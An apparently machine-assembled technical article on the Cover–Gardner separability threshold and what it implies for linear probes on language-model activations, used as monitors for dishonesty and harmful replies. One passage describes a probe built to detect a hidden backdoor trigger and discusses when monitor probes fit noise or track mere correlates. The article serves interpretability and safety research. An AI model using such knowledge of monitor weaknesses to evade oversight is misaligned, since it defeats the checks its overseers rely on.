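# Does the Cover-Gardner separability threshold limit what linear probes can find in model activations?

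## Linear probes and the worry that they fit noise

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network to detect a concept, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request is dangerous. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a cutoff. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio with introducing the method in 2016. They applied it to image classifiers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Azaria and Mitchell used it in 2023 to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. Probes now also serve as monitors on deployed models, since running one takes almost no compute.

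Researchers often have only tens or hundreds of labelled examples, while an activation in a current model has thousands of dimensions. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a hyperplane, the flat boundary that a linear classifier draws, can fit completely random labels on up to about two examples per dimension, and the physicist Elizabeth Gardner extended the result in 1988. Probes are often trained on far fewer examples than this, and a perfect fit then gives no evidence that the activations hold the concept. How much this limits what probes can find depends on what a researcher uses the probe for.

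### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of d numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds two updates to it: an attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the vector after layer l as

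hₗ = h₀ + Σₖ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ), with k running from 1 to l,

where h₀ is the vector that enters the first layer. This running sum is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token position, and most probes take it from the residual stream.

A model's width, d, grows slowly with its size. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B led the dense open models (those that use all their parameters on every token) on the Arena leaderboard in June 2026. Its width is 5,376, according to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. *Kimi K3* has about ninety times as many parameters as Gemma 4 31B, and its model card gives a width of 7,168. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives widths of 4,096 for the smaller of its two models and 7,168 for the larger.

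Some of the newest models don't use the standard residual stream. DeepSeek-V4 carries four parallel vectors per token, so the full state of its larger model has 28,672 numbers per token, although each layer still takes in a single vector of 7,168. Kimi K3 connects its layers through learned attention weights, as Raschka describes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, so the plain sum above doesn't hold exactly for that model. Anyone who probes such a model has to specify which vector's dimension is d.

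### Training a probe

A text has many tokens, and the researcher must first reduce it to one vector x, usually the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens. Averaging is a linear operation, so it makes no difference whether the probe scores the average activation or averages its scores over tokens. The score is

f(x) = w·x + b,

where w holds the d weights and b sets the cutoff. The probe predicts "concept present" (y = +1) when f(x) is positive and "concept absent" (y = −1) when it is negative.

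Most training methods choose w and b by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores miss the labels. Logistic regression, the commonest choice, minimises

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ f(xᵢ))) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

Each example adds a lot to the sum if its score has the wrong sign, and almost nothing if its score is large with the right sign. The last term is regularisation, a penalty on large weights whose strength is λ. It is needed when some hyperplane separates the training data, because without it doubling w and b would always lower the loss, and the weights would grow without limit. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) uses this loss with λ = 1 and extra weights that balance the two classes. It leaves b out of the penalty and first rescales every dimension to zero mean and unit variance, using statistics from the training examples alone. Choosing λ well requires labelled data that the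 probe has not trained on, which may not exist. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) fixed their penalty in advance, reasoning that someone with one to ten positive examples has too few to set any aside.

Other methods use different objectives. A support vector machine finds the hyperplane with the largest margin, which is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest training point. If no hyperplane separates the points, it allows some violations with a penalty. Least squares treats the labels +1 and −1 as target values and minimises Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))². When there are fewer examples than dimensions, infinitely many weight vectors typically bring that sum to zero, and the usual choice is the shortest.

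A difference-of-means probe computes its direction without a search, as w = μ₊ − μ₋, the mean activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. Because it isn't optimised to classify each training example correctly, it may misclassify some of them even when a separating hyperplane exists. One refinement multiplies this direction by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix to account for correlated dimensions. When n is below d, the covariance matrix estimated from the training examples has no inverse, so this version also needs regularisation.

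### Scoring a probe

Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the probe classifies correctly. Held-out accuracy is the same share on examples the probe was not trained on. When labels are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train the probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. The test examples must not be close relatives of the training examples, so *Beyond Linear Decodability* keeps all examples that share a layout in the same part.

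Many papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives the probe catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, as the cutoff moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC does not depend on b, so a probe with a badly placed cutoff can have an AUROC of 1 and an accuracy of 50%. The strict end of the curve matters most for a monitor that processes large volumes of ordinary traffic, so Tyagi and Heimersheim also report the share of positives the probe catches when it flags only 1% of negatives.

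### More dimensions than examples

The load, α = n/d, is the number of labelled training examples, n, divided by the number of dimensions, d. Recent studies mostly use loads far below 1. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained monitoring probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations. Tyagi and Heimersheim paired one to ten positive examples with 340 negatives in one task and 1,750 in another. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) trained on 1,000 sentences and tested on 500. The widths of the older models in the table, apart from Gemma 3, come from *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026).

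| Work | What the probe detects | Model | d | n | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkervarty | high stakes, harmful replies, instruction following | Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 10–590 | 0.002–0.11 |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | dishonesty | Llama 3.3 70B | 8,192 | 341–350 | 0.04 |
| *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* | environmental, social and governance content | Gemma 4 31B | 5,376 | 1,000 | 0.19 (one layer) |
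| Tyagi and Heimersheim | spam | Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 1,751–1,760 | 0.49 |

These loads approximate a probe's freedom to fit the data. Checkervarty's probe, for instance, weights the tokens of a conversation by their own scores, so it does not act on one fixed vector per example.

A small example shows why low loads cause concern. The three points (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) are in general position in d = 3 dimensions, meaning that no subset of d or fewer points is linearly dependent. Here, that means the three points do not share a plane through the origin. Suppose each point is labeled +1 or −1 by a coin toss, giving labels y₁, y₂ and y₃. The weights w = (y₁, y₂ − y₁, y₃ − y₂) give the points scores of exactly y₁, y₂ and y₃. For the labels +1, −1 and +1, for example, the weights are (1, −2, 2). Because this works for any labels, a plane through the origin can split the points in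 all eight possible ways. The probe therefore reaches 100% training accuracy on random labels, but it has only a 50% chance of predicting the coin toss for a fourth point.

Nothing in the argument depends on the number three. Fitting n labels exactly means solving n linear equations in d unknowns, and if the points are linearly independent a solution exists whenever n is at most d. With 590 independent activations in 5,376 dimensions, some hyperplane fits every one of the 2⁵⁹⁰ possible labellings. Cover's count carries the limit from d to about 2d, because a classifier needs only the sign of each score to be right and not its exact value. For Gemma 4 31B that means about 10,750 examples. (A free cutoff b acts like one more dimension in which every point has the coordinate 1, which hardly matters at this size.)

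Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern in general terms in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warning that probes risk picking up "spurious correlations due to the high dimensionality of hidden activations". They call for tests on data unlike the training data, and their list of open questions includes how to regularise a probe so that it generalises well.

### Four meanings of success

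When someone reports that a probe has found a concept, they may mean that a hyperplane separates the training data, that the probe predicts new examples, that the probe's direction is close to the concept's direction, or that the probe predicts the concept itself rather than something that tends to accompany it. In practice, one of these claims is sometimes true when another is false, and they require different evidence.

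Separability depends on the training points and their labels, not on how the probe is trained, so a heavily regularised probe may misclassify points that another hyperplane would separate. The threshold at α = 2 applies directly to separability. For activations in general position at the loads in the table, separation is almost certain whatever the labels are, so a researcher can't learn anything about the concept from a training accuracy of 100%.

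A probe that could fit random labels may still predict well on a real task, because the real labels may be related to the activations. With about 80 training examples, a load of 0.015, Checkervarty's probes for high-stakes situations and harmful replies came within a few hundredths of their best AUROC. They ranked unseen conversations nearly as well as probes trained on seven times the data, even though a hyperplane could have fitted 80 random labels perfectly. The same cut in training data lowered the AUROC of the instruction-following probes by up to 0.21, so a low load can still do harm. A held-out test measures how well a probe predicts without reference to d. If a probe gets 90% of 500 independent test sentences right, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points whether the activations have fifty dimensions or five thousand, provided that the researcher did not use those sentences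 to choose the probe.

A probe can predict well and still point in a different direction from the concept. Closeness is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Two random directions in 5,376 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance, even though the angle is about 73 degrees. A probe with that cosine can still separate the two classes if they lie far enough apart. Barez and colleagues describe a difference-of-means probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 to detect when a hidden trigger had switched a model to harmful behaviour. The probe scored an AUROC above 99%, although its direction could come from pairs of yes-and-no answers unrelated to that behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues explained that the triggered and untriggered activations formed such distant clusters that many directions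 would separate them. Such a probe can work well as a monitor, but accurate prediction is not enough for someone who wants to steer the model by adding the direction to its activations, or to delete the concept from them. Barez and colleagues also caution that a direction that works may be only one of several ways in which the model represents the concept.

Even a probe that predicts well and has a stable direction may be tracking a correlate of the property it is meant to detect. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* cites Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that truth probes failed on statements as simple as negations, which led Marks and Tegmark to suggest that such probes pick up features that were only correlated with truth in the training data. Adding more examples of the same kind does not fix this, because the correlation holds in all of them,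 but examples designed to break the correlation can. In three of the four test sets for harmful replies, Checkervarty paired a harmful and a harmless reply to the same prompt, so a probe that detected only the topic would score at chance. Determining whether the model uses what the probe detects requires intervening on the activations.

The calculation behind the threshold assumes that the labels are unrelated to the activations, so how the threshold bears on prediction, direction and correlates still has to be worked out. Researchers train probes because they expect the labels and activations to be related. If they are, the outcome depends on how strong that relation is and on how the activations spread over their d dimensions.

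## How many random labels a hyperplane can fit

There are 2ⁿ ways to label n training points +1 or −1. If a fair coin decides each label, the probability that some hyperplane separates the two classes is the fraction of those labellings that a hyperplane can produce. Cover's function-counting theorem gives this fraction exactly for any points in general position. Its basic form covers hyperplanes through the origin, which correspond to probes with no cutoff b.

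### Counting the separable labellings

Let C(n,d) be the number of labellings that hyperplanes through the origin can produce on n points in general position in d dimensions. Cover found this number by adding points one at a time. The derivation is in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), a report for the US Air Force that preceded the 1965 paper.

Suppose we add a new point x to n existing points. For any separable labelling of the existing points, each weight vector that produces it also gives x a label. If all these vectors give x the same label, the labelling extends to the n + 1 points in one way. If some give +1 and others −1, it extends in two ways. C(n+1,d) therefore equals C(n,d) plus the number of labellings of the existing points that extend in two ways.

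To count those, suppose one vector in W gives x a positive score and another gives it a negative score. Every weighted average of these two vectors also lies in W, because the average of two scores with the right sign has the right sign. The score of x is zero for one of these averages, so W contains a vector whose hyperplane passes through x. Conversely, if W contains such a vector w, adding a small enough multiple of x to w makes the score of x positive, and subtracting it makes the score negative, without changing the sign of any other score. So a labelling extends both ways exactly when a hyperplane through the origin and x can produce it.

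The weight vectors of such hyperplanes are perpendicular to x, and they form a space of d − 1 dimensions. Their scores on the old points depend only on the projections of those points onto that space, and the projections are themselves in general position. The number of labellings that extend both ways is therefore C(n,d−1), which gives the recursion

C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d−1).

The recurrence needs two starting values. A single point can take either label, so C(1,d) = 2. In one dimension the weight is a single number whose sign fixes the labels of all the points, so C(n,1) = 2. Every other entry in the table is the sum of the entry directly above it and the entry above and to the left.

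| n | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | All labellings, 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 32 | 64 |

The column for d = 2 is easy to check by eye. A line through the origin of a plane crosses each point twice as it makes a full turn, and each crossing changes one label, so n points have 2n separable labellings. The general solution is

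C(n,d) = 2·Σₖ binom(n−1, k), with k running from 0 to d−1,

where binom(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. To verify it, put the formula into the right-hand side of the recursion. The terms pair up as binom(n−1, k) + binom(n−1, k−1), which Pascal's rule turns into binom(n, k), and the sum becomes the formula for C(n+1,d).

Kuchelmeister (2024), in *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes*, traces the number of separable labellings, C(n,d), to the nineteenth-century geometer Ludwig Schläfli and the corresponding probability to J. G. Wendel in 1962, and notes that several people proved equivalent results in the early 1960s. Schläfli counted the regions into which n hyperplanes through the origin divide a space. His count applies here because each training point xᵢ defines a hyperplane in the space of weight vectors, made up of all w with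 w·xᵢ = 0. Crossing that hyperplane changes the label of xᵢ and of no other point. The n hyperplanes therefore cut the space into C(n,d) regions, one for each separable labelling. Gardner calculated the size of these regions.

### From the count to a threshold

Dividing C(n,d) by 2ⁿ gives the probability that a hyperplane separates random labels:

P(separable) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹)·Σₖ binom(n−1, k) = P(Binomial(n−1, ½) ≤ d−1).

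This is the chance of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When n is at most d, there are too few tosses to produce more than d − 1 heads, so the probability is 1. When n = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, so either heads or tails, but not both, must come up at most d − 1 times. The two cases are equally likely, so exactly half of all labellings of 2d points are separable.

For d = 4,096, the width of the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, the probability of separation is one half at n = 8,192. At n = 8,000, the expected number of heads is 3,999.5, with a standard deviation of 45. The limit of 4,095 is more than two standard deviations above that, so the probability of separation is about 98%. With 400 more examples, at n = 8,400, the expected number of heads is 4,199.5 and the probability of separation falls to about 1%.

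Cover also described this result as a waiting time. If we add randomly labelled points one at a time until no hyperplane separates them, the largest number that was still separable, N, has the same distribution as the number of tosses a fair coin needs to come up heads d times. Its mean is 2d, as the engineer J. Koford had conjectured while experimenting with early learning machines. Its standard deviation is √(2d), so the width of the transition relative to the mean is 1/√(2d), or about 22% for ten dimensions and 1% for 4,096.

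| d | α = 1.8 | α = 2 | α = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 50% | 33% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% | 9% |
| 4,096 | almost 100% | 50% | almost 0% |

Only the labels are random in this calculation. The points can be stretched, skewed or bunched together without changing any entry, as long as they stay in general position. Points drawn from any distribution with a density are in general position with probability 1. If activations repeat or lie in a subspace of fewer than d dimensions, they are no longer in general position, and hyperplanes can produce fewer labellings.

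Coin-toss labels are also the hardest to separate. Bruckstein and Cover conjectured this in 1985, and Kuchelmeister recounts that Wagner and Welzl proved it in 2001 for independent examples from any continuous distribution. A relation between labels and activations can therefore only raise the probability of separation, so a concept that the activations encode can remain separable at loads above 2.

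Well above the threshold, a perfect fit is strong evidence that labels and activations are related. With d = 4,096 and three examples per dimension, the chance that a hyperplane can separate 12,288 random labels is below 10⁻³⁰⁰. High but imperfect training accuracy is much weaker evidence at this ratio. A hyperplane can fit just under 2d of the 3d examples perfectly and match about half of the rest by chance, giving a training accuracy of about 83% on random labels. A hyperplane that minimises errors over all the examples will do at least as well.

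### The cutoff and the VC dimension

Most probes have a cutoff b, which acts like one more dimension, so the count becomes C(n,d+1). General position then means that no d + 1 of the original points lie on the same hyperplane, whether or not it passes through the origin. For d = 4,096, the halfway point moves from 8,192 examples to 8,194, and the probability of separation at 8,192 rises from 50% to 50.9%. The cutoff matters much more when one class is far more common than the other, because it lets the hyperplane leave nearly all the points on one side.

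The threshold at 2d differs from the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, another measure of how much a classifier can memorise, though the two are easy to confuse. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a type of classifier can label in every possible way, given a suitable placement of the points. It is d for hyperplanes through the origin and d + 1 for hyperplanes with a cutoff.

With one point more than the VC dimension, a hyperplane can still fit almost every labelling. The formula gives C(d+1,d) = 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 2, so exactly two labellings of d + 1 points cannot be fitted. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions satisfy an equation Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ = 0, and in general position none of the coefficients cᵢ is zero. The two labellings are the one that matches the signs of these coefficients and its exact opposite. If a weight vector w produced either one, the terms cᵢ(w·xᵢ) would all have the same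 sign, but they must sum to zero. With d = 4,096, a random labelling of 4,097 points has a 1 in 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ chance of being one of these two.

With between d and 2d examples, then, a hyperplane cannot fit some labellings but can very likely fit a random one. Learning theorists use the VC dimension to bound the gap between training error and test error for every possible distribution of data. These bounds are useful only when n is many times larger than d, so they give no assurance for a probe with a load of 0.1. Such a probe may still predict well, because the bounds have to cover even the worst distribution.

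Cover also asked how far the training data determine the label of a new point. He called a new point ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both fit the training data give it different labels. When n is below d, every new point in general position is ambiguous, whether or not the training labels carry a signal. This is because the training points and the new one together number at most d, so a hyperplane can fit any labeling of them.

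For larger n and random labels, the argument behind the recursion gives C(n,d−1)/C(n,d) as the share of separable labellings that leave a new point ambiguous, for hyperplanes through the origin. In high dimensions this share stays close to 1 up to a load of α = 2 examples per dimension. Beyond that it approaches 1/(α − 1), which is one half at α = 3 and one tenth at α = 11. Random labels are almost never separable at those two loads, so these figures describe only the rare cases in which they are.

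A perfect fit alone therefore cannot explain the predictions of a probe trained at low load. Cover set aside the tendency of examples in the same class to lie close together, and training algorithms that place the hyperplane midway between the classes. Probes rely on both to predict. The training method picks one of the many hyperplanes that fit the training data, and whether that hyperplane predicts well depends on how the two classes are arranged.

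### Gardner's volume of solutions

Elizabeth Gardner came to the problem through physicists' work in the 1980s on networks of simple on-off units that store patterns and recall them from damaged copies. Physicists wanted to know how many random patterns the best possible network could hold. For each unit, this reduces to Cover's question of whether one set of weights can give the right output for every pattern. *The space of interactions in neural networks* (Mézard, 1989) describes Gardner's approach. She calculated the fraction of all possible networks that stores the patterns, rather than analysing a particular learning algorithm.

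In the notation used for probes, each activation has d independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, and the labels are random. Rescaling w does not change the sign of any score, so all weight vectors can have the same length, √d. Gardner asked for which of them

yᵢ (w·xᵢ)/√d ≥ m for every example i.

The left-hand side is the distance from point i to the hyperplane, counted as negative if the point is on the wrong side. So m is a margin, measured in standard deviations of a single coordinate. With m = 0, the condition only requires every point to be on the correct side. A positive margin lets a network tolerate small errors in its inputs, as *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) explains. The Gardner volume, V, is the fraction of weight vectors of length √d that satisfy the condition for all n examples.

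For m = 0, the average of V over all labellings is easy to compute but uninformative. The C(n,d) regions that Schläfli counted fill the whole sphere of weight vectors, so their fractions add up to 1 and the average over all 2ⁿ labellings is exactly 2⁻ⁿ. This average halves each time n increases by 1, with no change in that pattern at n = 2d. Beyond n = 2d, most labellings have no solution, but the few that are still separable keep the average at 2⁻ⁿ.

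Gardner needed the typical volume, which she got by averaging the logarithm of V. A simpler example shows why. The product of a hundred independent random numbers, each equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, has an average of 1. But a typical outcome has about fifty of each, so the product is about 0.75⁵⁰, which is less than a millionth. The average is as high as 1 only because a few products are enormous. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the typical value of a sum of many independent terms is close to its average. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, apply the same reasoning to V, because each additional example multiplies V by a random factor.

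Averaging a logarithm is hard, and physicists get round the difficulty with the replica method. It starts from the identity

⟨ln V⟩ = lim (⟨Vʳ⟩ − 1)/r as r → 0,

where the angle brackets denote an average over random data. If r is a whole number, Vʳ has a simple meaning: it is the probability that r weight vectors, chosen independently at random, all fit the same training set. These r vectors are the replicas. Gardner worked out the average for whole numbers r and then carried the resulting formula down to r = 0, as if it held for every value in between.

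The calculation first averages over the data for a fixed set of r replicas. Each replica gives a random example a score that is the sum of d small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem the r scores jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. The correlation between the scores of replicas a and b is their overlap, q = (w_a·w_b)/d, which is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. The average therefore depends on the data only through the mean and variance of the coordinates, and on the replicas only through their overlaps. It contains a factor that grows exponentially with d, so when d is large, the overlaps that make the exponent extremal dominate. Finding these overlaps for every pair of replicas would be difficult, so Gardner assumed that all pairs have the same overlap, an assumption known as replica symmetry.

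The outcome is a formula for the typical volume in terms of the single number q. For large n and d with α = n/d held fixed, Shcherbina and Tirozzi, in *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem*, write it as

(1/d)⟨ln V⟩ → min over q of { α·E[ln H((m + √q·u)/√(1−q))] + q/(2(1−q)) + ½·ln(1−q) }.

Here u is a standard normal variable, E is the average over u, and H(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term accounts for the requirement to fit α examples per dimension. When solutions have an overlap of q, an example's score is the sum of a part shared by all solutions, with variance q, and a part that varies between them, with variance 1 − q. H is the probability that the varying part brings the score up to the margin. The other two terms account for how an overlap of q restricts the weight vectors.

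The value of q at the minimum is the typical overlap between two randomly chosen solutions. With no examples, it is 0, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. For m = 0, the overlap is about 0.06 at α = 0.1 and about 0.6 at α = 1. At α = 0.1, or ten dimensions per example, two hyperplanes can both fit the training labels perfectly while their directions are 86 degrees apart, so a perfect fit gives almost no information about which direction a probe should have.

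As more examples arrive, the solutions crowd together. Capacity is the load at which q reaches 1 and the typical volume shrinks to nothing, which is how *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (2025) defines it too. The formula for the volume shows where this happens. When q is very close to 1, ln H is approximately −(m + u)²/(2(1−q)) if m + u is positive, and approximately 0 if it is negative. The expression in braces then comes close to

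{1 − α·E[(m + u)₊²]} / (2(1−q)),

where (z)₊ stands for z when z is positive and for 0 otherwise. If α is small enough for the numerator to be positive, the expression climbs steeply as q approaches 1, and the minimum stays at some smaller q. Once the numerator is negative, the expression plunges towards minus infinity, and the volume vanishes. The changeover comes when the numerator is zero. Working out the average gives Gardner's capacity for margin m:

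α_c(m) = 1/E[(m + u)₊²] = 1/[(1 + m²)Φ(m) + mφ(m)],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. With m = 0, only positive values of u contribute, which is half of a total variance of 1. The capacity is therefore 1/½ = 2, in agreement with Cover.

### Random labels with a wide margin

Cover's count shows only whether a separating hyperplane exists, while Gardner's formula also gives how wide a gap it can leave. *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* (Clark and Sompolinsky, 2024) derives her formula without the replica method and shows where the width comes from.

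They start from the support vector machine. Its weight vector is a weighted sum of training points, each multiplied by its label, and only the points that lie exactly on the margin have a weight above zero. Suppose that the other examples alone would put a given point at a distance z from the hyperplane, where z is a standard normal variable. If z is already greater than m, the point needs no weight. Otherwise its weight has to make up the shortfall, m − z. The squares of these shortfalls add up to the squared length of w. Since that length is fixed, the sum comes to 1 per dimension:

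α·E[(m − z)₊²] = 1.

This is Gardner's formula again, since z and −z have the same distribution. The short derivation wrongly treats the weights as independent of the data, and Clark and Sompolinsky point out that the same assumption leads to a contradiction elsewhere in the problem. They get the same capacity when they include the correlations between weights and data, and they trace this lucky agreement to a symmetry of the problem.

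The derivation also shows that a fraction Φ(m) of the training points, those with z below m, end up exactly on the margin. The table gives the number of examples for d = 5,376, the width of Gemma 4 31B.

| Margin m | Capacity α_c(m) | Examples at d = 5,376 | Share of points exactly on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10,752 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 5,167 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 2,793 | 84% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1,076 | 98% |
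| 3 | 0.10 | 538 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 207 | almost 100% |

At α = 0.1, a hyperplane can separate random labels with a margin of about 3. Least squares gives almost the same number. When n is below d, the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of exactly +1 or −1 has a squared length of about n/(d − n) on random data. Every training point then lies about √((d − n)/n) = √(1/α − 1) from the hyperplane, which is 3 at α = 0.1. The margin is large because, with few points in many dimensions, each point has a large component that it shares with none of the others, and the probe can use that component to put the point on the correct side.

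A plot of the training scores would show two narrow spikes, at −3 and +3, with nothing between them. This would look like strong evidence for the concept, but new activations have no such gap. The hyperplane was fitted without them, so their distances from it follow a standard normal distribution, and their labels are equally likely to fall on either side.

Checkervarty's monitoring probes operate well inside this range. If the variance is equal in every dimension, random labels allow a margin of about 2.9 for the largest training set, 590 examples in 5,376 dimensions, and about 8 for 80 examples, which were nearly enough for two of the three kinds of probe. A margin counts as evidence only if it exceeds what random labels would allow on the same activations. Unlike Cover's count, the random-label margin depends on how variance is distributed across dimensions, so the figures in the table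 do not apply directly to a real model.

### Which parts have proofs

Cover's count is an exact theorem for every n and d. Gardner's derivation was not a proof because it relied on two assumptions that need not hold. She assumed that a formula that holds for whole numbers r continues to r = 0 in a particular way, and that every pair of replicas has the same overlap.

Mézard clarified what the assumption of equal overlaps means physically. He derived Gardner's results with the cavity method, which adds one example to a large system, then one weight, and requires the enlarged system to have the same statistics as the original. This works only if the weights of a randomly chosen solution are nearly uncorrelated with each other, and so are its scores on different examples.

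Geometry gives a reason to expect this for ordinary probes. Each example rules out the weight vectors on one side of a hyperplane. However many examples there are, the remaining vectors form a single convex region, so the solutions never split into separate clusters with different overlaps.

If the weights can only be +1 or −1, the solutions are isolated points and the argument fails. Lucibello and Malatesta show that with equal overlaps, q reaches 1 at α = 4/π, about 1.27. That can't be the capacity, because d two-valued weights hold only d bits, too few to store 1.27d random labels. Krauth and Mézard calculated in 1989 that the true capacity is about 0.83, and according to Lucibello and Malatesta, mathematicians completed the proof only in 2024.

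For weights that can take any value, Shcherbina and Tirozzi gave a full proof of Gardner's formula for the typical volume, at every load up to capacity and every non-negative margin. They also proved that the logarithm of the volume goes to minus infinity above capacity. Their proof depends on convexity. They first replaced the sharp requirement that every example reach the margin with a smooth penalty. They then used the Brunn–Minkowski theorem, a classical result about the volumes of parallel slices through a convex body, to prove Mézard's assumption that the correlations are weak, which let them make the cavity argument rigorous. The hardest step was removing the penalty at the end.

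*Another look at the Gardner problem* (Stojnic, 2013) gives a simpler proof of the capacity formula. It compares the n × d table of random coordinates with two random vectors, g with n entries and h with d entries. Inequalities for Gaussian variables imply that, in high dimensions, a hyperplane with margin m exists if h is longer than the vector with entries (gᵢ + m)₊, and does not exist if h is shorter. The squared length of h is close to d, and that of the other vector is close to n·E[(m + u)₊²]. These two values are equal exactly at Gardner's capacity.

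Less is certain about how well a hyperplane can fit random labels above capacity, where a perfect fit is impossible. Gardner and Bernard Derrida used the replica method to calculate the minimum number of errors, but when Shcherbina and Tirozzi published their proof, mathematicians had confirmed results for that problem only at small loads. The absence of a proof matters little for probes with far fewer examples than dimensions, since they can fit random labels perfectly.

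## What happens when the labels follow a real signal

Labels for a real concept depend to some degree on the activations, and statisticians have studied two models of this dependence in detail. In the logistic model, an activation's position determines the odds of its label. In the Gaussian mixture model, each class forms a round cloud of activations around its own mean. Both models let us calculate how far a signal moves the separability threshold, and the Gaussian mixture also gives a short formula for held-out accuracy.

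### The threshold for logistic labels

Suppose an activation vector x follows a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and its label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β·x)) and −1 otherwise, where β is a fixed vector. The signal strength γ is the standard deviation of β·x. At γ = 0, both labels are equally likely whatever the value of x, and as γ grows, the labels come closer to following an exact linear rule, the sign of β·x.

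Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, calculated where the data stop being separable in this model. The maximum likelihood estimate is the weight vector that minimises the logistic loss without a penalty, and it exists only when no hyperplane separates the data.

Their proof uses a geometric picture that also explains Cover's factor of two. For any weight vector w, the signed scores yᵢ(w·xᵢ) of the n training examples form a point in n-dimensional space. As w varies, this point moves over a d-dimensional subspace. The data are separable if the subspace enters the region where all n coordinates are positive. With coin-toss labels the subspace has a random orientation, so the probability that the data are separable is the probability that a random subspace enters that region.

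The region's statistical dimension measures this. It is the average squared length of the point, in the region or on its boundary, that is nearest to a random Gaussian vector with n entries. Here the nearest point is the vector with its negative entries set to zero, so the statistical dimension is n/2. A random d-dimensional subspace almost certainly enters the region if d plus the statistical dimension is greater than n, and almost certainly misses it if the sum is less than n. The condition for entering is therefore d + n/2 > n, which is the same as n < 2d.

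A signal makes the target bigger. Candès and Sur rotate the coordinates so that the first one carries the whole signal and the other d − 1 contain only noise. The probe can give the signal coordinate any weight and choose any cutoff, so the noise coordinates only have to correct the examples that are still on the wrong side. The enlarged target has a statistical dimension of (1 − h)n, where

h = min over t₀ and t₁ of E[(t₀Y + t₁V − Z)₊²].

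Y is the label, V is the label times the signal coordinate (rescaled to variance 1), and Z is an independent standard normal variable. The data are separable when the load α is below 1/h.

With balanced labels and no signal, the minimum is at t₀ = t₁ = 0, which gives h = ½ and the usual threshold of 2. At γ = 1, the best classifier gets about 67% of labels right and the threshold is about 2.3. At γ = 3.1, the best classifier gets 84% right and the threshold is about 3.8. The threshold keeps rising with γ because a hyperplane can always separate labels that follow an exact linear rule.

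Candès and Sur checked the formula on simulated data with n = 4,000 examples and up to 2,400 dimensions. For each combination of dimension and signal strength, they generated 50 data sets and used linear programming to look for a separating hyperplane in each. The boundary between separable and inseparable data followed the predicted curve closely. With balanced random labels, none of the data sets with more than two examples per dimension were separable.

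Stretching the activations does not move this threshold, because any invertible linear map turns a separating hyperplane into another. Only the load and the overall signal strength matter, as Zhao, Sur and Candès (2020) point out in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models*. Tang and Ye (2020), in *The Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, extended the result to other curves relating activations to label probabilities, and to many distributions with elliptical contours like a Gaussian's but heavier or lighter tails. They warn that the formula may fail for some distributions, such as the log-normal.

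### Unequal classes

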